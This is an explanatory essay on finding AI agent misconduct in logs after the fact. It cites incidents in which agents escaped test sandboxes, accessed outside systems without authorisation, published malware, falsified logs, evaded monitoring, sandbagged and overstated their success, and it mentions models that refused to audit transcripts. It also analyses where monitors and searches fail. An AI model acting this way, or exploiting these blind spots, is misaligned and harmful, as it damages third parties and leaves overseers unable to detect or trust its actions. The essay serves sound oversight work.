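Poor work can be even harder to detect than misconduct. Suppose the software company's agents solve 80% of ordinary tasks but only 70% of equally difficult security fixes. They fail often enough on both that no single failure would make a reviewer suspicious. The company would need to compare about 290 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need to know that the tasks were equally difficult, which no monitor can determine from a transcript. Even if the company found a clear difference, it wouldn't know whether the agents lacked skill, had poor instructions or weren't trying.

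Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks with known answers makes their performance easier to compare. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests alongside monitoring and adversarial audits. Fixed tests can reveal a drop in quality that isn't visible in individual transcripts, while monitoring can catch behaviour nobody thought to test for.

### What companies publish

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help other companies learn what can go wrong, but they can't show how well the monitoring works, because a company can report only the failures it has found.

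To judge that, an outsider needs several figures, because a failure can escape at each stage. Go back to the software company that monitors nearly all its ordinary work but none of its tests, so that only half of its failures occur in work it monitors. If the automated layers send 80% of those to a person, and people recognise 90% of the failures they see, the share that leads to action is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%

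The company could truthfully announce that it monitors 99.9% of its coding traffic, and outsiders couldn't tell that it acts on only about a third of its failures. A high detection rate for the first layer would be just as misleading if later layers discarded many of the real cases. The company could test the whole chain by planting failures at the start and counting how many lead a person to act, as long as the planted failures resemble real ones and the reviewers can't tell them apart. Recording the time from each planted failure to the response would also show which kinds of harm the system could have prevented.

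## Searching complete logs after an incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test. Anthropic had months of transcripts from its own cybersecurity evaluations but had generally reviewed only a sample of them. It began a much larger search two days after the disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company had found the three incidents of unauthorised access that it reported that month. They involved six runs, the earliest from April.

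Without the transcripts, Anthropic might never have learned of these incidents. Neither it nor the firm that built the tests had known the internet connection was open, and the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

### Why the first search missed a batch

Anthropic had a lot of material to get through and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an *agentic search*, in which a model decides where to look and what to open instead of applying the same check to every transcript. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

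Anthropic searched the 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the missed set as a separate batch. The mistake therefore seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to search. Anthropic had been wrong about which tests were connected to the internet, so a list based on that belief was likely to have gaps, which reading the listed transcripts more carefully would not have fixed.

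The software company could reduce this risk by building its list from a different source. If all its agents call their models through one gateway, the gateway's records show every run. If those records show 10,000 runs in a day and the search opened 9,400 transcripts, someone should account for the other 600 before the company reports that it found nothing. The searching agent's summary isn't enough, because models sometimes make claims about logs they never opened.

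### A wider search in two stages

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, over 3,400 times as many as before. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training tasks, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. The software company would take more than 130 years to produce that many transcripts.

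The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. A simple program can do this because it doesn't need to understand what the agent was doing. This stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, which Claude then reviewed in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Most of the saving comes from the first stage. If a model could review a transcript for ten cents, reviewing all 481 million would cost about $48 million, while reviewing 9.2 million would cost less than $1 million. If the model wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless transcripts in that smaller set, people would still have about 9,200 false alarms to check.

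### What the wider search can rule out

Given this result, these transcripts are unlikely to contain many more incidents as obvious as the four, but they could still contain some. The first stage would miss an agent that reached the outside world through an internal service if no public address appeared in its transcript. It would also miss harm that didn't involve the internet, such as deleting an internal database. In the second stage, Claude could misjudge what it read.

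The four known incidents served as a small test of the scan's recall, much as planted faults would. The scan found all four, but a scan with a recall of only 47% would still do so about 5% of the time, so this result alone supports a recall of at least about 47%. Even that figure may be too high, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, and all of them came from tests built by the same firm. Other kinds of incident might be harder to find.

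A better test than checking a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would be to hide 100 varied, made-up incidents in the archive and count how many the two stages find. Even if a perfect reviewer found no incidents in a random sample of three million, the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate would be about one in a million, by the rule of three. That rate would still allow for more than 470 incidents among the transcripts set aside.

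A search can also turn up less serious cases. In an August scan of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. A company's own logs may not show what its models do elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5 in August, and Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts separately.

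### The cost of reading closely

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered far fewer transcripts in much more depth. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Semafor compares the amount of text to 10,000 novels, which would take one person about 30 working years to read at six hours a novel.

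The investigators therefore had models do most of the reading. They used roughly $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised their text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

This comes to about $300 per transcript, although the total also covers other work, such as analysing the agents' messages to one another. At that price, closely reading the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second stage would cost about $2.8 billion. An organisation can afford this kind of reading only after a search has narrowed the archive to a small number of transcripts.

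The first set of transcripts METR received was also incomplete. For the first two visits, its investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised concerns about gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and gave them an overlapping set of 1,196. The first set contained little more than a fifth of the transcripts they eventually reviewed.

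They then tested whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from a separate record of the agents' communications and looked in the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the set contained a little over 90% of the activity. The software company could run a similar test by picking 100 changes at random from the product's version history and looking in the transcripts for the actions that produced them.

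### Doubts about the AI readers

The agents that read the transcripts for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but the reports were hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

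The readers also tended to be too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not clearly identify an agent's action as malicious. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have overstated the problem. A second opinion from the same model can therefore repeat the first one's bias and make people more confident in a wrong answer.

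Some of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no specific sign that its readers were lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available.

Anthropic found a related problem when it tested one of its monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. In the most serious one, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor raised an alarm only because the agent had written that it had caused harm. A company searching its logs could therefore run the search twice, with and without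 the agents' reasoning, and investigate anything that either search flags.

### How well models audit transcripts

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. The transcripts came from MALT, a METR dataset of agents working on software and research tasks. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

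At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do. The sandbagging figure may not hold for real cases, because researchers typically created the test examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have solved this. Still, a company that plans to use a model for an urgent investigation should check beforehand that the model will do the work.

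Catching more of the misbehaviour meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, provided the auditor's error rates are known. If p is the true share of bad transcripts:

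share flagged = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Solving for p gives:

p = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 500 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and an auditor has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 400 bad transcripts and 475 harmless ones, or 8.75% of the total. The formula gives (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 5%, which is the true share of bad transcripts. But the auditor misses 100 bad transcripts, and more than half of its flags are false.

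This works much less well for rare failures. Only 0.2% of the software company's transcripts contain a serious failure. If the company believes its auditor's false-alarm rate is 5% when it is really 5.5%, the formula estimates a failure rate of about 0.87%, more than four times the true figure. If the true rate were 2%, the same mistake would give an estimate of about 2.7%. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore applies best to fairly common misbehaviour, or to auditors whose false-alarm rate is very low and well measured.

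Some misbehaviour is common enough for reviewers to compare its rate between models or over time. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own agents. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, which is roughly 170 sessions for each.

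### Asking new questions of old transcripts

Anthropic could search for unexpected internet access in August because it had kept its transcripts, even though nobody there knew in January that they would want to run this search. Keeping only a random sample would probably not have been enough. The four incidents involved seven runs. If Anthropic had kept a random 5% of its transcripts, it would have had a 5% chance of having the January run and about a 30% chance of having at least one of the seven.

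Investigators can also reread the same transcripts and correct their first interpretation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and been reckless, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

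One reason was an experiment with the transcript of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

A complete transcript also lets investigators restart an agent from a chosen point and change one detail. In one such test, Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. Such tests can suggest remedies, such as repeating the limits throughout a long task. But the rest of the transcript stays fixed, so an agent might respond differently if it had received the reminders from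 the start.

### How long discovery took

The table shows how long it took the companies to find what their agents had done.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | From 8 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 12 days |

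Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took another three days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company didn't discover or disclose two other incidents, which it rated "critical", until months later.

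Searching accounted for only a small part of Anthropic's delay. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, but it started only because a competitor had disclosed an incident. It found the fourth because it was preparing files for an outsider. Regular searches would find known kinds of failure sooner. If the software company searched its logs on the first of every month, it would find such failures about two weeks after they happened, on average. It still wouldn't find a new kind of failure until somebody thought to look for it.

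These delays also affect the victims. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when the company learns of it. Until then, the affected organisation may not know that it needs to change its passwords or repair its systems.

Even two weeks is too late to prevent the original harm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model published malicious software that was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it in that time. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor could have stopped many of the later actions. Anthropic says monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

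### What the logs leave out

Even full logging misses whatever the system doesn't record. Some of METR's transcripts had gaps because the agents' computing environments restarted, and others seem to have ended early. Some communication took place on services outside the main record. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The software company could avoid that work by recording the time of every action from the start.

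Logs can also be wrong. METR estimates that agents falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. It found no large-scale falsification, but couldn't rule out that agents had succeeded in changing records later. The company should keep a second record on a system that its agents can't write to, and compare the logs against it.

A transcript also includes only what the agent saw. It may show that an agent sent a command to someone else's server, but not what happened there afterwards. Anthropic suggests that its monitor missed harmful actions in one transcript partly because it was hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm had occurred. To establish the damage, investigators may need the victim's own records, which could have been deleted by the time anyone asks.

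Agents that employees run through private accounts may leave no trace except an unexplained connection in the network log.
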